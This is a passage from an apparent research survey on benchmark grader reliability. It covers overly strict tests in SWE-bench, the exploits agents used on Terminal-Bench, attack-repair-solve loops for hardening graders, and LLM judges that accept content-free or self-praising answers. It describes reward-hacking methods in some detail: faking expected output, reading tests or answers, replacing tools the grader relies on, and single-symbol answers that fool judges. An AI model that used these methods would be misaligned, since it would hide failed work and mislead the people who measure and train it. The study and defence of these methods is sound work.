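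The faulty grading programs also rejected correct patches. In one task, every correct patch has to update an example configuration file, and the hidden tests came with their own changes to the same file. The old grader could not apply those changes on top of the agent's edits, so it failed the patch without testing it. Because of problems like this, the graders wrongly failed 44 runs across two models.

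A second engineer checked each rewritten instruction by solving the task from the new text alone, without having seen the original task or the gold patch. The team kept the rewrite only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than rerunning the gold patch, because the engineer did not know what the tests required. But it covers only one person's solution, and another valid solution might still fail. Rajan's exploits on the new version also showed that some of its tests were still too lenient.

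### Automated checks for mismatched tests

Expert review is slow, so several groups have tried to automate part of it. BenchGuard (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*) gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment, and prompts it to look for inconsistencies between them. The model examines each component in turn, merges findings with the same cause and cites the lines that support each finding. It can also read programs that agents have written for the task.

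BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to validate. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one faulty task, the instructions ask for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searches the list for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet", so it rejects a list in the requested format.

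BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, is a better test of how much BenchGuard misses. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks, correcting 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the best single model found 13. The audit cost less than $15, but a person would have to sort through the models' 383 findings, which include duplicates. Tu and colleagues have not tested BenchGuard on repairs to software projects like those in SWE-bench.

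Aggarwal and Hu built a check for strict tests in such projects. It gives two language models the instructions and the tests, but not the gold patch. Each model judges whether the tests would accept every reasonable fix that competent developers might write without seeing the tests or the gold patch. The check flags a task only if both models judge that at least one such fix would fail. On 206 tasks where it was already known whether the tests were strict, the check flagged 89% of those with strict tests and 4% of those without.

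It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The tasks with known answers were clear cases, so the error rates may be higher on borderline tasks. Wang, Xu and He found only one task in SWE-bench Verified whose tests require exact text that the issue omits. They mainly compared the issue with developers' descriptions and discussions of the change, while Aggarwal and Hu's models examined what each test requires.

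### Proving that instructions and tests conflict

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) is designed to give stronger evidence than a model's judgement. One agent reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a small program in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean then checks whether the intended behaviour fails any of the tests.

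For example, a Django issue requires four-digit years, so year 1 becomes "0001". Biyani and Dvijotham changed the test to require "001". SpecGuard's program pads every year to four digits, and a Lean proof shows that no program can both follow that rule and pass the test.

They altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks in this way, so that each contradicted its description. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that took a majority vote of five model verdicts, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both:

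| Result | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found in altered tasks | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict found and proved | 51.1% | none |
| Altered task wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No conclusion on an altered task | 34.9% | 0% |
| Conflict reported in an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard finds slightly fewer conflicts than the judge but wrongly clears far fewer tasks, because it often returns no conclusion. The judge could also return no conclusion, but its majority verdict never did. With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, it found nine, proved eight of those, and reached no conclusion on 12.

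Lean verifies that the proof is correct, but not that the translation into Lean is faithful. An expert read 60 of the proved cases and judged the translation faithful in 52. In one of the others, the connecting program never read what the test required, so the result was the same whatever the requirement was.

SpecGuard also cannot prove that most of the strict tests in OpenAI's audits are unfair. It looks for a proof that no program can satisfy both the description and the tests, but a strict test usually accepts at least one correct program, the gold patch. For example, a patch can fix pyreverse's diagrams and also contain a function called `get_annotation`, so there is no contradiction to prove. If the issue does not settle what a test checks, Biyani and Dvijotham think SpecGuard should reach no conclusion.

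### Why false rejection is harder to demonstrate

A builder can demonstrate a false acceptance with one patch that passes the tests and one input on which the patch clearly does the wrong thing. A rejected patch isn't enough to demonstrate a false rejection, because the patch may be wrong. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the bug. Two of the researchers read 50 repairs that failed the hidden test but passed all the others. Three were legitimate, 45 had left the bug in place, and two were unclear.

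Demonstrating a false rejection therefore requires a correct solution that the tests' author did not foresee, and a reason to believe that it is correct. The gold patch is little help in judging correctness, because the alternative solution will differ from it on the detail in dispute, and comparing the two cannot show whether that difference matters.

Zhang and colleagues produced such alternatives for SWE-Gym, the training collection in which they also looked for wrong patches that pass. A Claude model and a GPT model examined every check in the tests that fail before the fix and should pass after it. If either model thought a check might reject a correct patch, coding agents based on the two models each wrote a patch that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch on the detail being checked, and ran the tests on it. The researchers counted a task's tests as too strict only if they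 rejected one of these patches and the models considered the patch a reasonable reading of the issue.

By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had tests that reject a correct fix. Running the tests proves that they reject the patch, but a model still judges whether the patch is valid. The two models reviewed each other's patches and debated them on 374 tasks, usually because they had disagreed or were unsure, and this cleared 171 of those tasks. The 1,091 include 128 tasks on which the models never agreed. Two of the researchers also read 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the verdicts, and for 33 of them both concluded that neither the issue nor the code settled the detail being checked.

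The repairs give some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a patch. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the issue in 184 tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model then solved each of those tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

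Aggarwal and Hu instead collected 2,186 existing patches from 30 leading agents. These patches had failed only the tests for the fix, on tasks that both of their models had flagged. A language model loosened the disputed requirements, and 61% of the patches then passed. If the newly passing patches and the 11,162 patches from the same agents that had passed the original tests were all correct, the original tests had rejected about 11% of the agents' correct patches. This estimate is rough because it also assumes no false rejections on the other tasks.

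Some of the newly accepted patches are probably wrong, because a looser test can also accept incorrect patches. One issue is a request for the code checker Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder and use the one set by a standard, given in the issue as `~/.local/share`. The original test required a different folder, so all 30 agents failed. The looser test accepts the folder from the issue, but it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue does not support. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

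Several independent solvers can make the same mistake, so their agreement on a behaviour that the tests reject doesn't prove the tests are unfair. Five tasks produced 96 of the 120 patches that passed only because of the forced loosening. Aggarwal and Hu read two to four of the patches for each task. In four of the five tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed the same kind of related case, so the original tests were right to reject them.

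A high pass rate among agents doesn't prove that a task's tests are fair. Aggarwal and Hu's examples of fair tests were 94 tasks that human reviewers had cleared and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved with differing code. Aggarwal and Hu's two models still flagged four of them, including one that requires a fixed order for a list and another that requires an exact error message. Nearly every agent had made the choice that the tests required, so their patches could not show whether the tests would reject a valid patch that made a different one.

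## Terminal tasks: attacking a grader, repairing it and rechecking honest solutions

In a terminal task, an agent works at a command line inside a container, which is an isolated software environment. The agent might configure a web server, recover deleted files or train a small model. When it finishes, test scripts inspect results such as the files it left behind, the programs it started or the output of a command.

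In a terminal task, the agent can change almost anything in the container, which gives it many ways to fake a result. There are usually many honest ways to do the task too, so a repair that blocks a fake can also reject a correct solution. Anyone who repairs the grader therefore has to retest it for both false acceptance and false rejection. Zhong and colleagues automated this process in June 2026, and several of them published a revised version in October.

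### Telling exploits from honest solutions

Zhong and colleagues began with the audit described earlier, which found exploits in 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, published the resulting exploits as a dataset. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks, which the researchers then attacked again. A language model classified each run as a serious exploit, a minor one, an honest solution or a failure. This step mattered most for Opus, which often solved the task despite its instructions:

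| Attacking model | Runs that passed | Honest solutions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,146 | 1,027 (48%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,533 | 38 (2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,169 | 151 (13%) |

Counting every pass as an exploit would have almost doubled Opus's total. The researchers hand-checked only tasks where the model had called at least one run an exploit, so they could not tell how many exploits the model had mistaken for honest work.

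The number of hackable tasks is less certain than the number of exploits. *Terminal Wrench* lists 331 hackable tasks out of 1,860, after removing duplicates across the five source collections. The October paper counts 409 (22%). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 14 of 89 tasks to 47. Both papers report 3,632 exploit runs, so the difference probably comes from the rule for counting a task as hackable.

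### Kinds of exploit

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the exploits into 11 overlapping classes. In 62% of the runs, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 29%, it made up the expected output. Smaller classes included following the wording of the instructions while defeating their purpose (23%), reading the tests or the answers (15%), and replacing system tools or libraries (12%).

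Most of these exploits depend on a gap in one task's tests. In some tasks, though, the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. Another asks the agent to capture network traffic and report where a program sends suspicious requests. An attacker found the right addresses without capturing any traffic. The grader was wrong to accept that report only if the task's designer wanted the agent to demonstrate the technique, rather than just find the addresses.

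A builder can also look for exploits in the record of the run. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* says that an agent will judge every passing run submitted to the leaderboard, and that runs with reward hacking will score zero. Bercovich and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as such a judge, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of exploits when it could read the attacker's reasoning, but 44% when it could see only the commands and their output.

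The 82% probably overstates how much the judge would catch in ordinary use. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the reasoning in those runs still refers to the instruction to cheat. When the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove these references, the judge caught 62%.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known exploits in Terminal-Bench tasks, such as a hidden copy of the solution, and records whether agents use them. This makes detection reliable, but only for the planted exploits.

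### The attack, repair and solve loop

Zhong and colleagues' method for repairing graders gives three jobs to language models. One attacks the grader, one repairs it and one solves the task honestly:

1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers exclude the task.
2. The attacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the work, with a summary of each failure before the next attempt. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the grader robust.
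3. The repairer receives a description of the successful exploit and edits the tests or the container. It cannot edit the instructions or the reference solution. If it judges the supposed exploit to be a legitimate solution three rounds in a row, the loop stops here too.
4. The solver attempts the original task with the repaired grader. If it passes, the loop keeps the repair. If it fails, the loop discards the repair, and the repairer tries again with a record of the failure.
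5. The attacker starts again on the repaired grader, for up to ten rounds in total.

The rounds are necessary because one task often has several unrelated exploits. In the virtual display task described earlier, attackers faked the installed software, the running process and the output of the command that lists resolutions. Each trick worked on its own, so a fix for one could leave the other two open.

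Step 4 runs the repaired grader on a real attempt. This is safer than asking a model whether the repair looks right, because the judge in Rajan's study often approved tests that didn't work. In the standard setup, the attacker can read the grader's code for the first eight rounds but not afterward, so the last rounds test the grader under more realistic conditions.

### What happened without an honest solver

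KernelBench shows what can go wrong when no solver attempts the task again after a repair. Each task is to write a GPU program that runs faster than PyTorch's version, and the grader compares the two programs' outputs and running times. Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to attack the grader and to repair it. To save computation, they left out the solver and checked each repair by rerunning the reference solution.

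They then tested the grader for one task, multiplying square matrices, with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made 49 attacks without hints and about as many honest attempts. An attack counted as successful if the grader reported a speed-up of at least 12 times.

| Version of the grader | Successful attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest Gemini solutions accepted | Honest Opus solutions accepted |
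|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 98% | 90% |
| After round 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After round 5, then relaxed | 61% | 98% | 92% |
| Final | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, then relaxed | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The final grader blocked every attack by rejecting everything the two models submitted, including honest work. One of its defences blocked the PyTorch function `load_inline`, which the task's instructions demonstrate but the reference solution never calls.

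Late in the run, the repairer happened to write a test solution that used the function, noticed the failure and narrowed the defence, but the following rounds copied the broad version back from other tasks. Afterwards, the researchers showed the repairer an honest solution that the grader had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This produced the relaxed versions in the table.

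Relaxing the final grader did not make it less secure, but relaxing the round 5 grader let 61% of attacks through. Much of the round 5 grader's apparent protection had come from rejecting all submissions. An attack success rate of zero therefore means little without the pass rate for honest solutions under the same version of the grader.

### One shared grader or many separate ones

KernelBench was also easier to harden because all its tasks use the same grader. The researchers ran the loop on 100 tasks at once and let the repairers share general defences. Repairs from 45 of the tasks went into the shared collection. The final grader for matrix multiplication contained defences discovered on 13 other tasks, but none discovered on the matrix multiplication task itself.

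Terminal-Bench tasks have separate tests and share only some setup code. A better check of a disk-monitoring script does nothing for a task about a web server. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 77 of these tasks, this time with Gemini 3 Flash as an honest solver, and tested the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Passed before repair | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
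| Attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks with a description of a known exploit | 50% | 39% |
| Honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The attack figures include some runs in which the attacker solved the task properly. With those runs removed, attacks without hints fell from 31.5% to 12.7%.

The eight known exploits came from people who had studied Terminal-Bench's weaknesses, and they take over tools the grader relies on. All eight became less successful, but the most effective still worked in 73% of attempts, down from 87%. The loop can repair only what its attacker finds, and agents were less inventive than the people who discovered these exploits.

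The honest pass rate fell by 11 points even though the loop kept a repair only if the solver passed. One passing solution shows that the task is still possible, but other valid methods may no longer pass. In a task about debugging a logistic regression, the repairer added a check on the model's gradients. This caught agents that had faked a successful result, but it also rejected honest solvers that had added regularisation, a standard way to limit overfitting. Some of the rejected attempts may have been wrong, but removing the few that a model suspected of cheating left the fall almost unchanged.

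### Separating the agent from the grader

Known exploits kept working on Terminal-Bench largely because the tests ran in the same container the agent had just used. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with BenchJack, an automated tool that attacks whole benchmarks. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, without solving a task.

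One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones that left Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified highly vulnerable. On four benchmarks with safer designs, three rounds reduced the share of hackable tasks to below 10%. Wang and colleagues conclude that patches cannot fix a poorly isolated benchmark, so builders have to redesign it. Their loop has an attacker and a repairer but no honest solver, so the lower attack rates do not show that the repaired graders still accept honest work.

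Terminal-Bench 3.0 made this design change by copying the agent's output files into a separate container and running the tests there. It keeps the files, so its maintainers can also regrade old runs after changing a test. Under the versioning scheme introduced with Terminal-Bench 4.0, loosening an overly strict grader or closing an exploit requires regrading, while changing the agent's environment requires rerunning the agents.

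### Weaker models hardening graders against stronger ones

The October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), isolates the grader before the first attack. A program runs the reference solution, records which files the solution changes and uses them to list the outputs to copy into the grader's container. The list starts out broad, and the repairer can shorten it. The attacker can read the list and the grader's code in every round.

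The researchers wanted to know whether a weaker model could protect a grader against stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Luna attacked and repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks for up to 15 rounds. Three stronger models then tested the graders, with three attempts per task in each condition. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original grader | Isolated grader | Isolated and repaired |
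|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful attacks with known exploits described | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Successful attacks with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Isolation accounted for more than half of the fall in attacks without hints and most of the fall in attacks with known exploits. It did little against an attacker that could read the code, because such an attacker can design its output files to satisfy the tests.

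The fall from 69.9% to 12.1% is not directly comparable with the earlier fall from 39% to 17%, because the two studies used different attackers and tasks. Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so their starting rate does not apply to Terminal-Bench as a whole.

Both studies used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which allows a closer comparison. Its confirmed exploits without hints fell by similar amounts, 60% in June and 65% in October. The October gains were clearer on two other measures. Its success rate with known exploits fell from 23.2% to 1.0% in October, compared with a drop of about a fifth in June. Its honest pass rate fell by only 1.6 points in October, compared with 11 points in June.

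### Attackers with and without the grader's code

Letting the weaker attacker, Luna, read the code made the final graders more secure against stronger attackers that could not read it. Opus 5's final success rate without hints was 12.1% when Luna could read the code and 25.8% when it could not.

In the June study, repairs based on attacks without access to the code made known exploits more successful on Terminal-Bench, raising confirmed cases from 43% to 51%. The attacker had never tried to take over the grader's tools, so the repairs did not protect them. The researchers think the extra test code also gave the known exploits more to target.

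A model in training usually cannot read the grader's code, so the 12.1% is more relevant to it than the 63.1%. But Opus 5 had only three attempts at each task, while a model in training can make many more and learn from the reward which ones worked. The 63.1% shows how many weaknesses remain for it to find.

### Several checks for honest work

Zeng and colleagues also replaced the single honest attempt with three checks on every repair. A model first reviews the changes and rejects any that weaken the tests or alter what counts as finishing the task. The program then replays a collection of honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a fresh solver attempts the task with no hints. The researchers removed the checks one at a time, and then all together, to measure what each contributed:

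| Checks on each repair | Honest attempts by Opus 5 that passed | Successful attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No replay of honest solutions | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solver | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No review of the changes | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 57.5% |

A builder who measured only the attacks would choose the version with no checks, even though it rejects far more honest work. The collection of past solutions protected honest solvers better than the fresh attempt did, and removing only the fresh attempt did not lower the honest pass rate.

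The fresh solver still exposed a fault that the stored solutions had not. One task is to write a command-line program that classifies images. After a repair shortened the list of files copied to the grader, all 11 stored solutions passed, but the fresh solver's program failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The repairer put the file back on the list and kept its new checks.

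The loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, excluding some calls to the judging and reviewing models. A cheaper alternative collected up to 15 exploits for each task and then made one repair, with the same checks. Opus 5 then succeeded in 83.3% of attacks with the code, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Repeated rounds probably help because each repair exposes new weaknesses, though the full loop also used more computation.

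The results were weaker on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. After the repairs, Opus 5 still succeeded in 35.1% of attacks without hints, down from 90.1% before. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

### When the attacks stop succeeding

The loop labels a grader robust when its own attacker has used all its attempts without success, so the label depends heavily on the attacker. In one version of the June experiment on KernelBench, Gemini 3 Flash attacked without the code and without defences shared from other tasks. The loop labelled the grader robust after two rounds, but Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its attacks, the same rate as against the original grader.

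The same weak attacker, when given access to the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. The stronger models' attacks had been failing since round 8. The other version had stopped early because the attacker searched poorly, not because the grader was secure.

The October loop requires at least one accepted repair before it applies the label, but the label can still be wrong. On a KernelBench task about computing averages, the loop accepted five repairs and stopped after three failed attacks. Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the calculation to a processor that the grader did not time. The label was better supported on a SETA task about managing background processes, where Opus 5 failed in all three attacks, even with the code, and passed in all three honest attempts.

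Zeng and colleagues describe the label as an empirical stopping outcome, not a security guarantee. Their results also show that the benefit of more rounds depends on the attacker. Without hints, Opus 5's success rate fell only from 13.1% after five rounds to 12.1% after 15. When Opus 5 had the code, its success rate fell from 72.9% to 63.1% over the same rounds and had not levelled off.

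## Language models as judges, with a reference answer or a rubric

Test scripts can check the files an agent leaves behind, but not whether medical advice is sound or whether a short phrase means the same as the sentence in an answer key. For tasks like these, builders use a language model as the grader, called a judge. A judge can handle wording that a rule-based check can't, but features of the text unrelated to correctness can also affect its grades.

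### Two ways to use a judge

If a task has a known answer, the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and rewards the response only if it matches the reference.

When a question has no single right answer, the judge scores the response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives each criterion a weight and calculates the reward by dividing the weight of the criteria met by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for explaining when to see a doctor, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for stating a safe dose. A response that omits only the dose earns 0.8.

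A judge can be wrong about one criterion and right about the others, so researchers usually count a rubric judge's errors by criterion.

### Better on a test set, easier to exploit in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, compared judges with rule-based checkers on mathematics. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label each one right or wrong. Two people checked 200 of the labels and closely agreed with them.

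More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a dataset of harder problems. To recover the correct answers that were rejected, the researchers added a judge that reviews only the answers a checker has rejected, as TinyV does. They tested several judges on these rejected answers, then attacked the judges with fake answers to 471 problems, including stray symbols, gibberish and sentences asserting that the answer is correct.

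| Judge | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted | Success rates of six kinds of fake answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, no extra training | 68% | 49% | 5–26% |
| The same model, trained as a judge | 73% | 62% | 11–35% |
| general-verifier, trained as a judge | 90% | 86% | 4–29% |
| xVerify 3B, trained to give a verdict without reasoning | 90% | 78% | 0–1% |

Training improved the DeepSeek judge, going by the first two columns of figures. The researchers then used both versions of the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the untrained judge, the model averaged 58.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.1% when a rule-based checker alone set the reward. The gain fell from 3.2 points to 2.0 when GPT-4o, rather than a rule-based checker, graded the benchmark answers.

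With the trained judge, the reward jumped at about iteration 450, but GPT-4o's grading of 1,000 sampled questions showed no matching improvement in accuracy. The model being trained had learned to exploit the judge by answering with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with a long run of meaningless text. Its benchmark scores then fell and training collapsed. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 58.1%, so the judge did little harm until the model found the exploit.

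The general-verifier judge was far more accurate on the test set than the untrained DeepSeek model, but training with it produced no better results. A test set of ordinary responses contains few answers that consist of a single bracket, so accuracy on it is a poor measure of how a judge will grade such answers.

Huang and colleagues call xVerify a discriminative judge because it gives its verdict directly. The other judges are generative, meaning they write out their reasoning first. Fake answers that include claims of being correct may cause errors in that reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy in this study exploited a trained generative judge but not a discriminative one. However, xVerify was also trained on about 190,000 examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

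### Answers with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same weakness in much larger judges. In one of their training runs, the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept rewarding them.

The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten content-free responses, some of them a single punctuation mark. On average across five datasets, the Qwen judge accepted these responses 67% of the time, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. One judge built specifically to check answers accepted a blank space as the solution to 67% of the problems in the MATH benchmark.

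These probes correspond to the empty attempt that builders run through a test script. Judges fail them often enough that they are worth running on many questions.

The remedy was to train a judge on more examples of the same kind. Zhao and colleagues had a model answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each response and labelled it wrong. Typical sentences announce that the solver needs to find two sets and their intersection. The researchers added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture:

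| Judge | Content-free responses accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on ordinary examples and first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training accounted for most of the drop in false acceptance, and the extra wrong answers mainly removed the worst cases. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether training on so many extra wrong answers had made the judge too strict. Its agreement with human graders on 500 responses barely changed, and its accuracy fell by half a point on one benchmark and rose by two points on a harder one. Those measures combine false acceptance and false rejection, so they could mask a small increase in false rejection.

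An easier fix is to give the judge only the response and the reference, without the question. On grade-school arithmetic, this cut the large Qwen judge's acceptance of content-free responses from 88% to zero. On general reasoning questions, acceptance fell only from 62% to 50%. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing also often requires the question.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) later tested the hardened judge on new strings found by a search. At least one of these fooled the judge on 2% to 10% of questions, but none did when it followed a written-out wrong solution. Li and colleagues also hardened a different judge and used it in training. None of the 20 runs with the hardened judge collapsed, compared with 8 of 20 with the original. Gupta and Joshi found that a fresh search still produced strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Hardening against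 known fakes therefore seems to protect a training run of ordinary length but does not remove the weakness.

The judges in Li and colleagues' tests replied with one word and no reasoning, and the general-purpose ones were still easy to fool. Reasoning has no consistent effect. When Zhao and colleagues let judges reason and took a vote of five verdicts, the large Qwen model accepted 51% of content-free responses instead of 67%, but the small one accepted 40% instead of 13%. xVerify's resistance probably comes more from its training than from its format.

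### Judges that reject correct answers

Testing with fake answers can only show whether a judge accepts wrong answers, but some judges reject too many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. They also cite a language model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

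The strict model may still be the better reward on a hard task. If 10% of attempts are correct, 23% of its rewards go to wrong attempts, compared with 78% for the lenient judge. However, it gives no reward to about four in ten correct attempts. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of error rates come from different tests, and the wrong answers given to AceMath were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to reject.

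An average false rejection rate also hides differences between easy and hard problems. Another judge in the survey, which worked without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. Its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers grew stronger. Testing a judge on a weak model's responses can therefore give badly wrong estimates of both error rates for a stronger model.

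### Near-misses with a verdict for every criterion

Testing a rubric judge takes more preparation, because each probe needs an intended verdict on every criterion. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built such probes for questions about images. A language model received the question, an ordinary response and the rubric, and rewrote the response so that it failed in one of three ways:

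- **No final answer.** The response discusses the method at length but never commits to an answer.
- **Off-topic.** The response is fluent and confident but about something else, such as algebra when the question is about geometry.
- **Plausible but wrong.** The response has the right form and coherent reasoning, but at least one important part of the answer is wrong.

The researchers added a fourth group based on attacks that had already fooled the judge, such as a technical-sounding description in place of the requested name. The model that wrote each probe also recorded which criteria the probe met, since a bad response can still meet some of them. Two other models checked that the record matched the text and that the response failed in the intended way. A simple program removed some probes that accidentally included the correct answer. The final set had 250 probes in each group.

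The judge being tested had three protections. Where a criterion concerned a definite value, such as a time or an option letter, the judge only extracted the value from the response, and a program compared it with the target. The judge could not see that target, so it could not copy it. It could not see the image either, so it could not work out the answer for itself and credit the response with it. Yu and colleagues removed these protections one at a time:

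| Version of the judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All protections | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Judge sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Judge sees the target values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to compare values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

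The last four columns show false acceptance rates. All four versions were about equally accurate on ordinary responses. The one without the program was slightly more accurate than the others, but it accepted more probes of every kind. The protections reduced false acceptance, but it remained common. Off-topic responses were the easiest near-misses to think of and also the easiest to reject, so a builder who tested only those would have thought the judge nearly perfect.

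In training, the full method beat rewards based only on the final answer by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks. The full method also rewarded intermediate steps, so this gain does not measure the value of the protections by themselves.

### Planting a preference in the judge

Probes show that a judge has a weakness, but not whether a model will find it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with planted weaknesses. The researchers scored each response with an ordinary judge, then added a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a particular feature in it. They recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the model began to optimize for the bonus.

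They tried four features with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, in separate runs on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. The table gives the training step at which both the bonus and the feature had become common enough to count as exploitation:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases that bless the reader | Never | 68 |
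| A fixed layout | 301 | Never |
| Praise of the response itself | 478 | 460 |

The timing followed how often the feature already appeared in good responses. In the first 60 steps, the particular words were about as common in good responses as in poor ones, so rewarding good work did not discourage them. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good responses as in poor ones, so the ordinary reward initially discouraged it. The order was the same in both sets of tasks, though the evidence comes from only six runs.

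A builder can measure this association on the untrained model's responses and repair the preferences most likely to be exploited early. The model began exploiting the self-praise bonus late, but training with it still lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, from 42.8 to 36.1, the largest loss of the three exploited preferences. Training without a planted preference raised the score to 47.4. In two of the eight runs, one that rewarded blessings in instruction following and one that rewarded a fixed layout on health questions, the model never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover the bonus, and that it might have discovered it in a longer run.

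Testing with another judge does not always reveal the damage. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares pairs of responses, the model trained to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted preference scored 8.5. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's judge shares some of the planted preferences.

Reading the training record worked better. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compared early responses with late ones, without access to the separate scores. It identified approximately when exploitation began in all six runs. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

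### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A bad response can score well on a rubric because the judge credited a criterion that the response does not meet, or because the response meets a criterion that is itself wrong. Using a better judge fixes only the first problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for misapplied criteria by having three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same responses. Only the judge changed, so any difference in score came from the judging. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the majority of the panel on 17.1% of criteria. It gave credit that the panel withheld on 10.3% of criteria and withheld credit that the panel gave on 6.8%. On science questions, these figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues call them false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of all criteria, so the share of unmet criteria that the judge credited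 must be higher than the reported false positive rate.

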